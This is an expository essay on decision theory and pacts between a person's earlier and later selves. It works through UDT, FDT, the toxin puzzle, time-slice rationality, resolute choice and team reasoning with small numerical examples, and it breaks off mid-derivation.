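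The pact is weakest on the first day. If the sequence starts on Monday, no earlier self helped Monday's self. If Monday's self knows this, the bottom row applies and it keeps its effort for art. Tuesday's self can work this out without checking, so it refuses too, as does every later self that reasons the same way.

Oesterheld describes the same collapse in a game called the donation ladder. Each person on a long list can either give the next person $5 or take $2. People who don't know their places have reason to give, because each probably has someone above them who reasons the same way. If they know their places, the first person takes the $2, the second expects this and does the same, and so on down the list. Oesterheld remarks that the 42nd person takes the $2 only because they think about the 41 people before them, and might do better not to think about them.

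A known last day threatened the dieter's pact, but it does no harm here, because the last self receives help from earlier selves and has no later self to help.

UDT ranks policies by a single set of values. If Monday comes first, helping achieves nothing by Monday's values. To have a reason to help, the first self would have to choose as though it might have had some other day's goals, whereas the hitchhiker had only to disregard the fact that she was safe. Averaging over the week does favor helping. If all seven selves help, six receive help, so a self that might be any of the seven can expect 3 × 6/7 − 1, or about 1.57, even if the last one wastes its effort. But this average counts art on Monday, joy on Tuesday and so on as if they were the same good.

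Repayment avoids this problem, because Monday's project can gain from what happens on Tuesday. Suppose Monday's self helps only if it expects Tuesday's self to repay it with art, at the same cost and benefit as before. If it predicts correctly with probability *p*, a Tuesday self that would repay can expect 2*p*, and one that wouldn't can expect 3(1 − *p*). Being a repayer is better if *p* is above 60%. But when repayment is due, Tuesday's self already has the benefit, as the hitchhiker did in town.

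### Who would cooperate this way?

A commenter on Christiano's post objected that both reasons seem to assume updateless agents, because an ordinary EDT agent would lose interest in cooperating once it learned how helpful Monday's self had been. It would keep cooperating only if it were unsure how helpful that self had been, or if it cared about worlds that don't appear to be real, for example because it might be in a simulation. Christiano agreed that cooperation would work only for agents that follow UDT or are unsure whether they exist only in someone's imagination. He added that readers who reject UDT could ignore the passage, which he had included to answer UDT's supporters, who might call the creature unreasonable for working against itself.

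The same figures apply to the exception for simulations. Suppose Monday's self predicts Tuesday's by simulating it, and Tuesday's self thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real. If it is real, it loses 1 by repaying. If it is simulated, repaying causes Monday's self to help, and the real Tuesday's self gains 3. Repaying therefore gains 1 on average, even for an agent that follows CDT, because the simulated self wants joy in the real world and not just for itself. But a creature that remembers yesterday and is sure it is real has no such reason to repay, unless it is updateless.

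### Paying to undo each other's choices

Even a partial change in goals can set an agent's earlier and later selves against each other. In *Against Discount Rates*, Yudkowsky argues that anyone who doesn't discount at a constant rate must work against their future selves. For example, such a person might pay a dollar in 2008 to make sure they get option A in 2011 rather than option B in 2010, then pay another dollar in 2009 to get B after all. They would then be $2 poorer and have the option they first paid to avoid.

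Wei Dai replied that an agent's earlier and later selves just have different goals, as two people might, and need not go to war over them. The selves might bargain, make commitments that a third party enforces, or use TDT. Even in ordinary game theory, the 2008 self can foresee that the 2009 self will reverse its choice, so the 2008 self keeps its dollar. That prevents the waste but gives the later self exactly the outcome it wants. Dai thought TDT made the game harder to solve and might give the earlier self some bargaining power. Dai didn't work out how much, but doubted that both selves would end up paying.

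A pact between selves with different goals is hard to work out because they have no obvious terms to agree on. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2009 that TDT worked only if an agent could treat the other's decision as a function of its own, either because the problem stipulates this, as with Newcomb's predictor, or because the situation is symmetrical, as with twins. Selves with different goals are not in a symmetrical situation, and nothing stipulates that one's decision depends on the other's.

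*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies a similar bargaining problem between agents with different values. They live in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other, so they can cooperate only because their choices are correlated. Treutlein suggests that they might all settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome with the highest product of the parties' gains over what each would have without a deal.

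Suppose one deal gives art and joy a gain of 2 each, and another gives art 1 and joy 5. The Nash solution is the deal with the larger product of gains, which is the second (5 rather than 4). A self that thinks gains should be equal would choose the first. Tuesday's self cannot tell Monday's self which rule it will use. If they use different rules, each may fail to do its part of the deal the other chose.

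Treutlein also finds that some of the cooperators can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise and dealing only with each other. In several simple examples, the gains from a deal shrink as an agent becomes less confident that the other agent exists. People who can't foresee what they will want in twenty years have similar trouble bargaining with their future selves.

An agent whose goals change only slightly may not need a pact. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) shows that an agent whose discounting is nearly consistent will have little reason to regret how its plans change. If the inconsistency is larger, the agent may gain by giving something up to commit itself in advance.

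Another commenter on *Against Discount Rates* suggests a deal between generations, in which people invest for the future and later generations remember and revere them. We can keep our side of such a deal without time travel, by giving the dead some of what they wanted. But the commenter notes that we do little of this for our own ancestors. Agents that update on what they know would also do little to repay them, because they already have whatever their ancestors left.

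### Does seeing the boxes change what you want?

Christiano thinks the transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the creature's week. In his version, the predictor fills the big box only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 whether you see that box full or empty, and you find the big box empty.

Before looking, you cared about every version of yourself you might turn out to be, in proportion to its probability. After seeing an empty box, you no longer care about the versions who see a full one, so you take the $1,000. On Christiano's account, your goals have changed, as the creature's do at midnight. But yours changed because you learned something, and you could have prevented that by closing your eyes.

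Christiano uses a thought experiment about himself to answer the obvious objection that only your beliefs have changed. At 7 a.m. he thinks there is an even chance that a bell will ring at 8. If someone asks him then whether the Paul who hears a bell or the Paul who hears silence should stub his toe, he doesn't mind which. Just after 8, having heard the bell, he would much rather it be the Paul who hears silence.

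So far, Paul might simply have learned which Paul is real. The next version rules this out by making both copies real. A machine copies him at 7 and sends the copies to different cities, only one of which has a bell. Until 8, neither copy knows which city he is in, and neither cares which of them stubs his toe. When the bell rings at 8, the copy who hears it starts to care much more about himself than about the other.

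Before entering the machine, Paul knew that there would be two of him, and he cared about both. By the time the bell rang, each copy cared only about himself. This counts against the view that each copy had cared about himself all along and didn't know which one he was. Christiano accepts that someone could insist Paul always cared about "the real me". In that case, the meaning of the phrase changed rather than the preference, and Christiano sees no difference that matters between the two.

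Dai described a similar agent earlier, in *Where do selfish values come from?* The agent begins by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. This agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

A person who would give the money away has less trouble with copying. Christiano would pay $1 in one city so that his copy in the other could have $2, since either can spend it on the same causes. If there is only one city and the bell has rung, it is less clear whether he should still care about people in the possible world where it didn't ring. He thinks equally rational minds could differ about this.

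This account explains well why people who would pay in counterfactual mugging can't persuade those who wouldn't, even when both sides agree on every fact, but it doesn't explain the dispute about identical twins. Under every theory, each twin wants money only for itself, and neither has learned anything the other hasn't. The twins disagree with a causal theorist about what follows from their choice, not about whom to care for.

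Dai accepts that much of the resistance to UDT comes from a difference in values but denies that the dispute is merely verbal, because an agent whose concern will narrow has reason to rewrite itself before that happens. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai also questions UDT's similar treatment of the Sleeping Beauty problem as a difference in preferences between thirders and halfers, because it is unclear where those preferences come from.

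### Locking in today's goals

If the creature could stop its goals from changing, it wouldn't need a pact, though fixing them can have strange results. A commenter on *Against Discount Rates* imagines an agent that gives full weight to benefits in the coming year, half weight to those in the following 99 years, and none to anything later. If it could rewrite itself, it would permanently fix today's date as the starting point. Its selves would then always agree, but after a century nothing it could do would matter to it.

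In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai points out that an AI that judged its values by those same values would freeze them, but a person might instead decide that the earlier changes were mistakes and undo them. Someone who restored the values they had before the first observation would no longer be selfish.

Christiano's argument for preventing change is strongest when chance will decide what the new goals are. For example, suppose a coin toss will determine whether you want art or joy tomorrow, and you will be able to make either 1 unit of whichever the toss picks or 3 units of the other. If you let your goals change, you will make 1 unit of what you then want, so you can expect 0.5 units of each. If you keep caring about both, you will make 3 units of the other, so you can expect 1.5 units of each. Both possible future selves would have agreed before the toss to keep caring about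 both.

A commenter replied that sufficiently similar versions of you that follow EDT could make such trades through their correlated choices, without any lock-in. Locking in mainly adds control over which future selves come to exist, and transfers to versions who are easy to help from versions with good opportunities to help, leaving some versions worse off.

The creature has a weaker case for locking in its goals than you do before the coin toss. Making Monday's love of art permanent would sacrifice the other days' goals rather than compromise between them. Another commenter compared it to brainwashing, because if the later self really is a different agent, we are forcing it to agree with us. The economist Robin Hanson likewise asked whether people should treat their future selves as slaves whose preferences they may mould. One answer is that a future self doesn't exist yet and so has no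 wishes to violate, whereas remoulding a friend goes against what the friend wants now. But that wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the preferences of future people count.

Christiano takes a middle position. He thinks the creature should respect its earlier and later selves' values much as it respects other agents' values, and that their similarity to it gives it some extra reason to do so. He is inclined to be generous towards the kinds of change human values have undergone over past millennia, and cautious about sufficiently new kinds. He doubts that preventing a change of goals is clearly right unless it requires very little sacrifice.

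Richard Pettigrew considers a human version of the choice in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He likes the idea, but he couldn't reverse the decision, and he expects to want the money to go to his children once he retires. He should accept the offer if he follows what Parfit called the present-aim theory, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes as acting on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones.

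Pettigrew would have Fernando take a weighted average of his different selves' values. Suppose he now values the gift to charity at 10 and the gift to his children at 6, and will later value them at 4 and 10. With equal weights, charity scores 7 and the children score 8, so he shouldn't sign. He should sign only if his present self gets more than 60% of the weight. This assumes that he can measure both selves' values on one scale, and the method alone doesn't determine the weights.

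In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew argues that future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them. Past selves may deserve some too, if they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is. Such a debt could give Tuesday's self a reason to repay Monday's without prediction or updateless reasoning. Thoma's doubt about the conference-goer also applies here, since Tuesday's self never agreed to the exchange. And if joy is all Tuesday's self wants, it won't care whether it owes a debt.

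## The objection that each moment's agent decides alone

Christiano's creature has new goals every day, so it is easy to think of its daily selves as separate agents. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2015) argues that we should judge the rationality of anyone's selves at different times as if they were separate agents, even if the person's goals never change.

On this view, what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times. When you decide what to believe, your own past or future opinions play the same role as other people's. Your past can still matter, but only through its effect on your present state of mind, for instance by leaving you with a memory.

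Hedden discusses an apparent counterexample to the view that each moment's agent decides alone. A physicist called Frank believes one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, though he has learned nothing new. Frank seems irrational, whereas a conference full of physicists who disagree about the same question doesn't. Hedden explains that Frank's selves all have the same evidence, while the physicists have different evidence. If the physicists had exactly the same evidence, they would have to agree too.

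One argument for the view comes from puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds an exact duplicate of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But we only need to know the Los Angeles duplicate's evidence to work out what she ought to believe. Hedden concludes that rational requirements don't depend on who is the same person as whom.

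The other argument relies on a mild form of internalism, the view that being rational means thinking sensibly given your own perspective, which Hedden takes to be your present mental state. In a case from Arntzenius, a coin toss sends you to Shangri-La either through the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, the guardians will replace your memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. If you go through the mountains, you can be certain of your route while you travel. Once you arrive, you should be only 50% sure of it, because you would have the same memories either way and your earlier certainty no longer counts.

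### Sequences of choices that end badly

Critics can reply that selves who don't coordinate may face a guaranteed loss of money. Suppose you think a medical test is equally likely to be positive or negative, and that a patient who tests positive has a 75% chance of being ill. But if you see a positive result, you will be only 65% confident that she is ill. With Hedden's figures, a bookmaker can offer you one package of bets today and, if the test is positive, another bet tomorrow. Each offer looks fair to you when he makes it, and he adds a cent to tempt you to accept.

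| | Positive, and she is ill | Positive, but she is well | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today's bets** | +$30 | −$70 | −$5 |
| **Tomorrow's bet** | −$35 | +$65 | No bet |
| **Total** | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Hedden points out that if the test is positive, your two selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each wants to accept its own offer whatever the other does, but both would rather neither accepted than both did. We don't usually conclude that two prisoners who both defect must be irrational, so Hedden sees no reason to conclude that about two selves who both accept.

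*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) explains why a sequence of choices can be bad even if no single choice in it is bad. On this account, your only options are the decisions you can make now. A sequence of acts spread over several years isn't an option, because it also needs your later selves to cooperate.

Hedden illustrates this with Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, a left-wing 20-year-old who expects to be right-wing by the time he inherits $100,000 at 60. He can now sign a contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

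If he believes he will stick to whatever he decides now, he should decide to make only the first gift. If he believes he has no control over his older self, signing is rational and so is making the second gift at 60, which means he wastes his inheritance without ever making an irrational decision.

Hedden's argument relies on the usual view that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational. Defenders of FDT deny this when the players reason alike. Even if the dieter's daily selves are as separate as the identical twins, they could have the same reason to cooperate. The view that each moment's agent decides alone is a stronger objection to a pact that requires a later self to act on an earlier self's information.

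### DiGiovanni's case against updatelessness

In a blog post, Anthony DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against updateless theories. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, before you see the boxes, you want your later self to leave the $1,000 behind. Your later self wants the same things as you, but she can see that the million is there, and giving up $1,000 can't make its presence more likely, so she does best by taking both boxes. If the predictor foresaw this and left out the million, DiGiovanni blames your earlier self's inability to bind the later one.

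A commenter on the post suggests that this leaves room for a "timeslice FDT". An agent that followed it would take one box when the contents were hidden, because its choice and the prediction would depend on the same computation. It would take both boxes when the contents were visible, and it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. If the commenter is right, DiGiovanni's argument counts against updatelessness but not against the twins' pact.

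DiGiovanni considers the objection that your earlier self can simply decide to leave the $1,000. If that decision will control what you do later, you should make it, but then you don't need UDT to explain why you follow through. An intention usually doesn't give you that control. Forming one doesn't oblige your later self to carry it out, just as announcing your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

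But people form intentions and carry them out all the time, and there is always some delay in between. DiGiovanni replies that usually either they learn nothing relevant during the delay, or the first decision has already determined what they will do. People also influence their later selves by changing what those selves want. Once you have dragged yourself to the gym, it takes less effort to exercise than to go home. If you promise to keep a secret, your conscience makes you reluctant to tell it. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine making yourself want to leave visible money behind in the same way.

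This is a good answer for the transparent boxes, where you learn something important before you act. But it doesn't explain why the saver should keep her plan. She learns nothing overnight and still wants to spend the $100 on Tuesday. If each self should do what is best by its own present values, she is right to spend it.

Another objection is that the later self is choosing a policy, and leaving the $1,000 is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that this policy makes the most money only from the perspective of someone who doesn't yet know what the boxes contain, so the objection assumes that updatelessness is correct. That is true, but DiGiovanni also assumes that an agent wins by doing what looks best given everything it now knows. A defender of UDT would reject this definition of winning, so it can't settle the dispute.

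Carlsmith raised a different challenge with Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, he would be willing to set up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city unless he paid the driver, so he asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to a case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you safe in the city. The driver, who is too frail to hurt anyone, demands that she burn $5, which she has no reason to do.

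The comparison leaves out the driver's prediction. If he had rescued you because he foresaw that your mother would burn the money, her choice would be linked to your rescue, and it would no longer be obvious that she should refuse to burn it.

DiGiovanni grants that it might be worth persuading yourself in advance that updatelessness is rational. But people also use updatelessness to justify views about what to infer from their own existence, and they never had an earlier self who didn't know whether it would exist and wanted to bind them.

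DiGiovanni also worries about fake commitments. People who overestimate how much their intentions bind them may act against their own interests to keep a commitment they could have broken all along, without getting the benefit of being committed. A supporter of UDT can accept this warning, because a good predictor rewards travellers who will actually pay, and some who sincerely intend to pay will not.

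### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your account hours before you were due to drink.

The billionaire forbids you to set up outside incentives to drink, such as the contract Mele (1992) imagines in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, which would give your most prized possessions to your worst enemy if you didn't drink. He also forbids you to hire a hypnotist or make yourself forget the relevant facts.

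By tomorrow afternoon, whether you get the money will already be settled, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this tonight, so it seems you can't intend to drink. On the time-slice view, this is bad luck, not a failure of rationality. You would bind yourself to drink if you could, but you can't, and tomorrow you will be right not to drink.

Unlike the hitchhiker's driver, who cares what she will do, the billionaire cares only what you intend. Whether you should drink under FDT therefore depends on how you form intentions. Suppose you can intend to drink only if you work out tonight that you will decide to drink tomorrow. Tonight's reasoning then includes tomorrow's computation. If that computation outputs "drink", you get $1,000,000 and a day's illness, and if it outputs "don't drink", you get neither, so under FDT you should drink. But if you could form the intention whatever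 you were going to conclude tomorrow, the money wouldn't depend on that computation, and you should not drink.

### Resolute choice

Some philosophers disagree with the usual answer and think that an earlier decision can make it rational to drink the toxin. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent of them.

A plan passes Gauthier's test if adopting it and carrying it out leaves you better off than you would have been without it. Drinking the toxin passes, because $1,000,000 and a day's illness are better than nothing. Paying in counterfactual mugging fails once the coin has landed tails, because you would have been better off without the plan, but an agent that follows UDT still pays.

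McClennen calls an agent resolute if it makes a plan and then acts on it, even though it would choose differently without the plan. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, illustrates this idea with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut. The table shows how much each of her selves values the possible outcomes.

| | She keeps to the diet | The dentist wires her jaw | She abandons the diet |
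|---|---|---|---|
| **Irene when she plans** | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Irene when she is tempted** | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Both selves would rather keep to the diet than have the jaw wired, so the earlier Irene can leave her jaw unwired on the understanding that the later Irene will keep to the diet. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief may persuade the later Irene to do so.

The table shows why Irene would like to be resolute, but it doesn't give the later Irene a reason to keep the bargain. By the time she is tempted, her jaw is already free, so she has what she bargained for, like the conference-goer who would rather be on the beach. Abandoning the diet is then worth 5 to her, and keeping to it is worth only 3. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes how both Gauthier and McClennen connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it.

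### Why keep to a plan?

In Bratman's planning theory, people settle some questions in advance because they have little time and reason imperfectly (Verbeek 2007, *Rational Self-Commitment*). If you plan to attend a conference, you can leave the details until later, but you stop considering whether to attend a faculty meeting on the same day. A plan is useful only if you don't keep reopening it. You can reconsider it, but without new information you normally have no reason to.

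Verbeek applies this to a modern Ulysses walking home to dinner with Penelope. He decides not to stop at a bar called the Sirens, although he expects to want to once his friends call out to him. He should keep to his decision because he has reason to distrust the judgment he will make outside the bar. An 11-year-old boy who can't stand girls, and expects this to change, has no such reason to distrust his later judgment, so he shouldn't resolve to avoid girls forever.

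One objection is that Ulysses seems to create a reason to go home merely by deciding to go home. Bratman calls this bootstrapping. Verbeek accepts that people can sometimes create reasons this way. For example, a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children might decide to toss a coin and give the treat to Jane on tails and to Peter on heads. If it lands tails, fairness requires her to give it to Jane, but only because of what she decided.

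Planning theory can explain why the saver should keep her plan, if Monday's judgment is more reliable than Tuesday's. It gives you less reason to drink the toxin, because neither haste nor temptation will be distorting your judgment tomorrow afternoon when you see that drinking would only make you ill. The hitchhiker is also thinking clearly when she reaches town.

Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, looks for a kind of decision that guides a later self without forcing or manipulating her. In the paper's example, a philosopher wants to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk, or hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill it. Or she could just decide to spill the ink, and do it tomorrow because she still sees that it is a good idea.

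In the ideal case, she reaches the same conclusion however often she reconsiders, because her reasons stay the same. Her judgments agree without influencing each other, much like the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune. In practice, an earlier decision saves her from thinking the matter through again. But Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that she is justified in relying on it only if she has good reason to believe that she would reach the same conclusion again. Someone who decides tonight to drink the toxin has no good reason to believe this.

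For Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, a later self has a reason to keep a plan because it was adopted and still deserves to guide her. Under FDT, it matters instead whether something else she cares about depends on the same computation as her choice. A traveller who never planned to pay has no plan to honour, but under FDT she should pay if the driver predicted her reasoning correctly. FDT also gives you no reason to drink the toxin, however firmly you resolve to, if the money didn't depend on tomorrow's reasoning.

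### Releasing yourself

If a plan binds you only because you made it, you should be able to cancel it. Kant noticed that someone who imposes an obligation can release the person under it, so an obligation to yourself seems not to bind you. Ferrero quotes the philosopher Richard Moran making a similar point about anyone who can bind himself: "I must recognize that I can also always unbind myself."

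Jean-Paul Sartre's example is a gambler who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. When he next has the chance, he realizes that his resolution is now only a memory and that nothing prevents him from gambling. He discovers that he has to make the decision again, even though he isn't weak-willed.

The philosopher John Broome holds that you are irrational if you neither carry out a decision nor repudiate it. That leaves the gambler free to repudiate his resolution, and Ferrero asks how a decision can have any authority if repudiating it is always acceptable. According to planning theory, the gambler shouldn't reopen the question without new information. This is a good reason not to reconsider if he distrusts his judgment at the table, but it doesn't help someone whose later judgment is sound.

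An agent that follows FDT avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on an obligation to itself. If one twin concludes that it can release itself from cooperating, so does the other, and both lose the benefit of cooperation. The gambler can use this argument only if he reasons about today's temptation the same way he will reason about later ones. Otherwise, releasing himself today implies nothing about what he will do tomorrow.

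### Deciding and predicting

On the time-slice view, you should treat your later self as another agent whose behaviour you may need to predict. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) thinks having to plan around your own future decisions like this is a sign that something has gone wrong.

Hieronymi distinguishes predicting that you will lose a match from deciding to lose it. You predict from evidence, such as your opponent's skill, but you decide because of what you think there is to gain by losing. A prediction can't replace a decision, but you can have both. Suppose a close friend is certain that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgment so completely that you become certain too. You still have to decide whether to adopt, and you can do so while remaining certain, because you expect the adoption to result from your decision.

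Predictions about your own behavior can also help you decide. If you are confident that you will tell the truth in court, you have a reason to agree to testify. If you know that you will never finish a book review, it is better to turn it down. In the second case you have to plan around your own failure to follow through, and Hieronymi calls this lack of unity an ordinary kind of weakness of will. Hedden, however, could find the self at each time rational.

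Sartre's gambler mistakenly treated his decision as if it had settled the future and left him nothing more to do. This is similar to DiGiovanni's fake commitments. The opposite mistake is to treat a prediction as if it made the decision for you.

Another mistake is to use a prediction as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen White, in which a man whose doctor has put him on a diet eats a pizza because he expects to give up the diet soon anyway. White argues that you shouldn't use your expected weakness to justify a pleasure you would otherwise have to forgo. You may still take that weakness into account. For example, someone who knows they will eventually reveal a friend's secret may be right to reveal it now if that will do less harm.

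Hieronymi's account makes good sense of the dieter, who can count on her later selves if they will see the same reasons to refuse the snack. It doesn't let you count on yourself to drink the toxin, because weakness isn't what will stop you. The hitchhiker can count on herself to pay if she will still follow FDT in town, because she will see a reason to pay. If she will follow CDT there, she can only predict that she will keep the money.

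## The objection that a pact needs a unified agent first

To count on yourself, you seem to need to think of tomorrow's self as you. But some accounts of bargaining between selves are meant to explain how a series of selves comes to act as one person. Ainslie, in *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, holds that the ego emerges from bargaining inside a person and is not a separate faculty. If selves can keep a bargain only when they already see themselves as one agent, this explanation is circular.

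The conference deal discussed in *Negotiating with Myself* (Thoma, 2016) raises the same difficulty. The later self will keep the deal only if she already regards it as her own, so the deal can't be what makes her regard it that way.

### Asking what the person should do

The philosopher Natalie Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, accepts that the selves must think of themselves as parts of one person, and tries to add this to decision theory. Standard models of choice over time treat each choice as made by a momentary agent. In these models, a person crossing a two-lane road is two agents. The first walks to the middle because she predicts that the second will want to continue to the far side. The person gets across, but neither agent can intend to cross the road, and a plan is only a correct prediction of what the later agent will do.

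Gold's solution comes from team reasoning, a theory of cooperation between people that Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed separately. Suppose two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that almost everyone chooses high, yet standard game theory can't explain why. Choosing high is best for a player only if they expect the other to choose it, and the other player is in the same position.

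A player who asks "What should we do?" can answer easily, because the pair does best when both choose high, so she chooses high. Gold sees willpower as a momentary self's ability to ask what the person over time should do.

Gold's main example is Jo, who has two days to prepare for an exam on the third. Each day of study makes that day worse by 3 and the third day better by 5. If Jo counted every day equally, she would study on both. But suppose each self gives her own day double weight. She then counts the loss from studying as 6 and the benefit as 5. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to the first self and then to the second.

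| | The second self studies | The second self rests |
|---|---|---|
| **The first self studies** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **The first self rests** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and two selves who each decide alone will rest. Studying on both days is worth 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 to Jo as a whole, and resting on both days is worth 0, so a self who asks what Jo should do will study.

Gold notices that this version makes team reasoning unnecessary. A self who simply cared about every day equally would study whatever the other did. So Gold changes the exam to one that Jo passes only if she studies on both days. Passing is worth 10, and a single day of study achieves nothing. If *p* is the probability that the second self will also take the person's point of view, the first self should study if:

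4p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 3/7

This fits the common belief that it's pointless to start a diet you will soon abandon. But it doesn't show that Jo needs to think of herself as a team. The second self knows whether the first one studied. If the first did, a second self who merely cared equally about every day would compare 4 with −3 and study too. The first self could predict this, so the same threshold applies if *p* is the probability that tomorrow's self will care equally about every day. Asking "What should we do?" matters more when the parties can't see each other's choices, as in the game of high and low.

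### How this differs from choosing an output

In the twins' case, an FDT agent asks, in Yudkowsky and Soares's words, "how this very course of reasoning should conclude." This resembles the team's question, and either question leads the twins to send the money. But an FDT agent keeps its own goals, whereas a team reasoner adopts the team's.

FDT and team reasoning recommend different choices if Jo's first two selves care only about their own day. Studying makes each of them worse off by 3, and all the benefit goes to the third self. Even if one computation determined what both of them did, under FDT they should rest, because each gets −3 from studying and 0 from resting. Under team reasoning they should study, because that is worth 4 to Jo.

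Team reasoning also doesn't require any dependence between the selves' choices. In the pass-or-fail exam, a first self who thinks there is an even chance that the second will take the person's view should study, even if nothing connects their reasoning. If she puts the chance at 30%, she should rest. An FDT agent who knows that tomorrow's choice comes from the same computation doesn't need a separate estimate of what tomorrow's self will do.

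A team can also give its members different roles. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) compares team reasoning with a Kantian approach, in which players consider what would happen if everyone reasoned alike. Team reasoning is essentially equivalent to one model of Kantian cooperation between programs, but it is very permissive. We can justify any outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off by inventing a suitable team goal, even one that always favours the same player. To apply the theory to Jo, we therefore have to decide how much each day counts, and counting them equally is only one option.

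### What makes a self take the wider view?

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how people come to reason as a team. Gold explains in *Team Reasoning* that, for Bacharach, it happens without their choosing it. People see a problem as "mine" or "ours" and reason accordingly. Noticing a common interest makes them more likely to see it as "ours", and noticing a chance to double-cross the other player makes them less likely to. Sugden thinks people can choose to reason as a team, but only if they have some assurance that the others will too.

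Gold suggests that a momentary self may identify with the whole person because she sees that her selves share long-term interests, or because she feels similar or connected to them. Daniel Bartels and colleagues found that people who felt more connected to their later selves were more willing to wait for a larger reward, and that strengthening this feeling made people more patient. Gold acknowledges in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control* that these people may just have cared more about their later selves, without any greater sense of acting as one agent.

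Gold also points to borderline personality disorder, in which people often have both an unstable sense of self and poor impulse control. This is weak support, because both traits are among the criteria for diagnosing the disorder, so some of the overlap comes from the definition.

Plans may help too. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, describes wanting exactly one biscuit with a cup of coffee. Having none would be better than having two, but after one biscuit a second will seem best. A standard agent who foresees this eats none, although she prefers one to none at every point. Gold thinks a resolution to stop at one can tell a later self who already identifies with the person what to do. It may also prompt a later self to identify with the person, by reminding her that she has a past and a future.

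The circularity objection is weaker if remembering a plan makes a self more likely to take the wider view, and taking that view makes her more likely to keep the plan, because each can then strengthen the other over time. Getting fit by exercising is similar, since you need some fitness to begin but less than you end up with. Memory and a few shared interests might be enough to start the process.

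The tempted self can still ask why she should take the wider view. Gold answers Thoma by comparing a person to a country in which each self governs briefly in turn. A new government can repeal its predecessors' laws, but its job is to govern for the whole country. The comparison explains how selves can be separate and still belong to one person, but it doesn't give the self in power a reason to act for the whole person.

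Gold concedes that reasoning about means and ends can't give a self a reason to identify with the person over time, because her ends depend on whether she identifies with the moment or with the person. Gold and Colman call the obstacles to such an argument "probably insuperable". Showing that the person as a whole does better isn't enough, since humanity as a whole might do better still if she identified with humanity. Gold looks for a different kind of reason, such as Christine Korsgaard's view that a person's projects require her to see herself as lasting through time. If no such reason succeeds, a self who gives in may be acting rationally by her own standards.

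### Selves that share a goal but not trust

Selves can also fail to cooperate when they want the same thing. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, a post from the AI safety research programme MATS, gives the example of Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he works late every night because he doesn't trust tomorrow's self to use the rest well.

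The post models an agent as a series of instances, one for each moment. Each instance sees everything its predecessors did and has beliefs about how its successors will respond to what it does. All the instances value the same stream of rewards and discount it at a constant rate, so their preferences never reverse. The agent is "locally rational" if no instance, given its beliefs, could expect to do better by acting differently. This is like a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

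Suppose each instance can earn 0, 1 or 2 a day, and each day's delay cuts a reward's value by 10%. They all follow the rule of earning 1 if every earlier instance earned 1, and 0 otherwise.

Earning 1 every day: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

Earning 2 once: 2 + 0 + 0 + ... = 2

Each instance therefore earns 1, and its beliefs about its successors are correct. But every instance would prefer that they all earn 2 every day, which would be worth 20, and no external obstacle prevents this.

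The pattern depends on a threat that the later instances have no reason to carry out. If one instance tries for 2 anyway, then under the rule the next should earn 0. But that next instance can get 2 today instead of nothing, even if it expects all its successors to earn 0 whatever it does. Game theorists call such a threat not credible, and they often require that each player's strategy still be a best response after any earlier move, including a mistake.

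That requirement would rule out the bad pattern completely. Let *m* be the lowest value that any history could leave an instance with. An instance can always earn 2 today and leave its successor with at least *m*, so if it does its best:

m ≥ 2 + 0.9m, and therefore m ≥ 20

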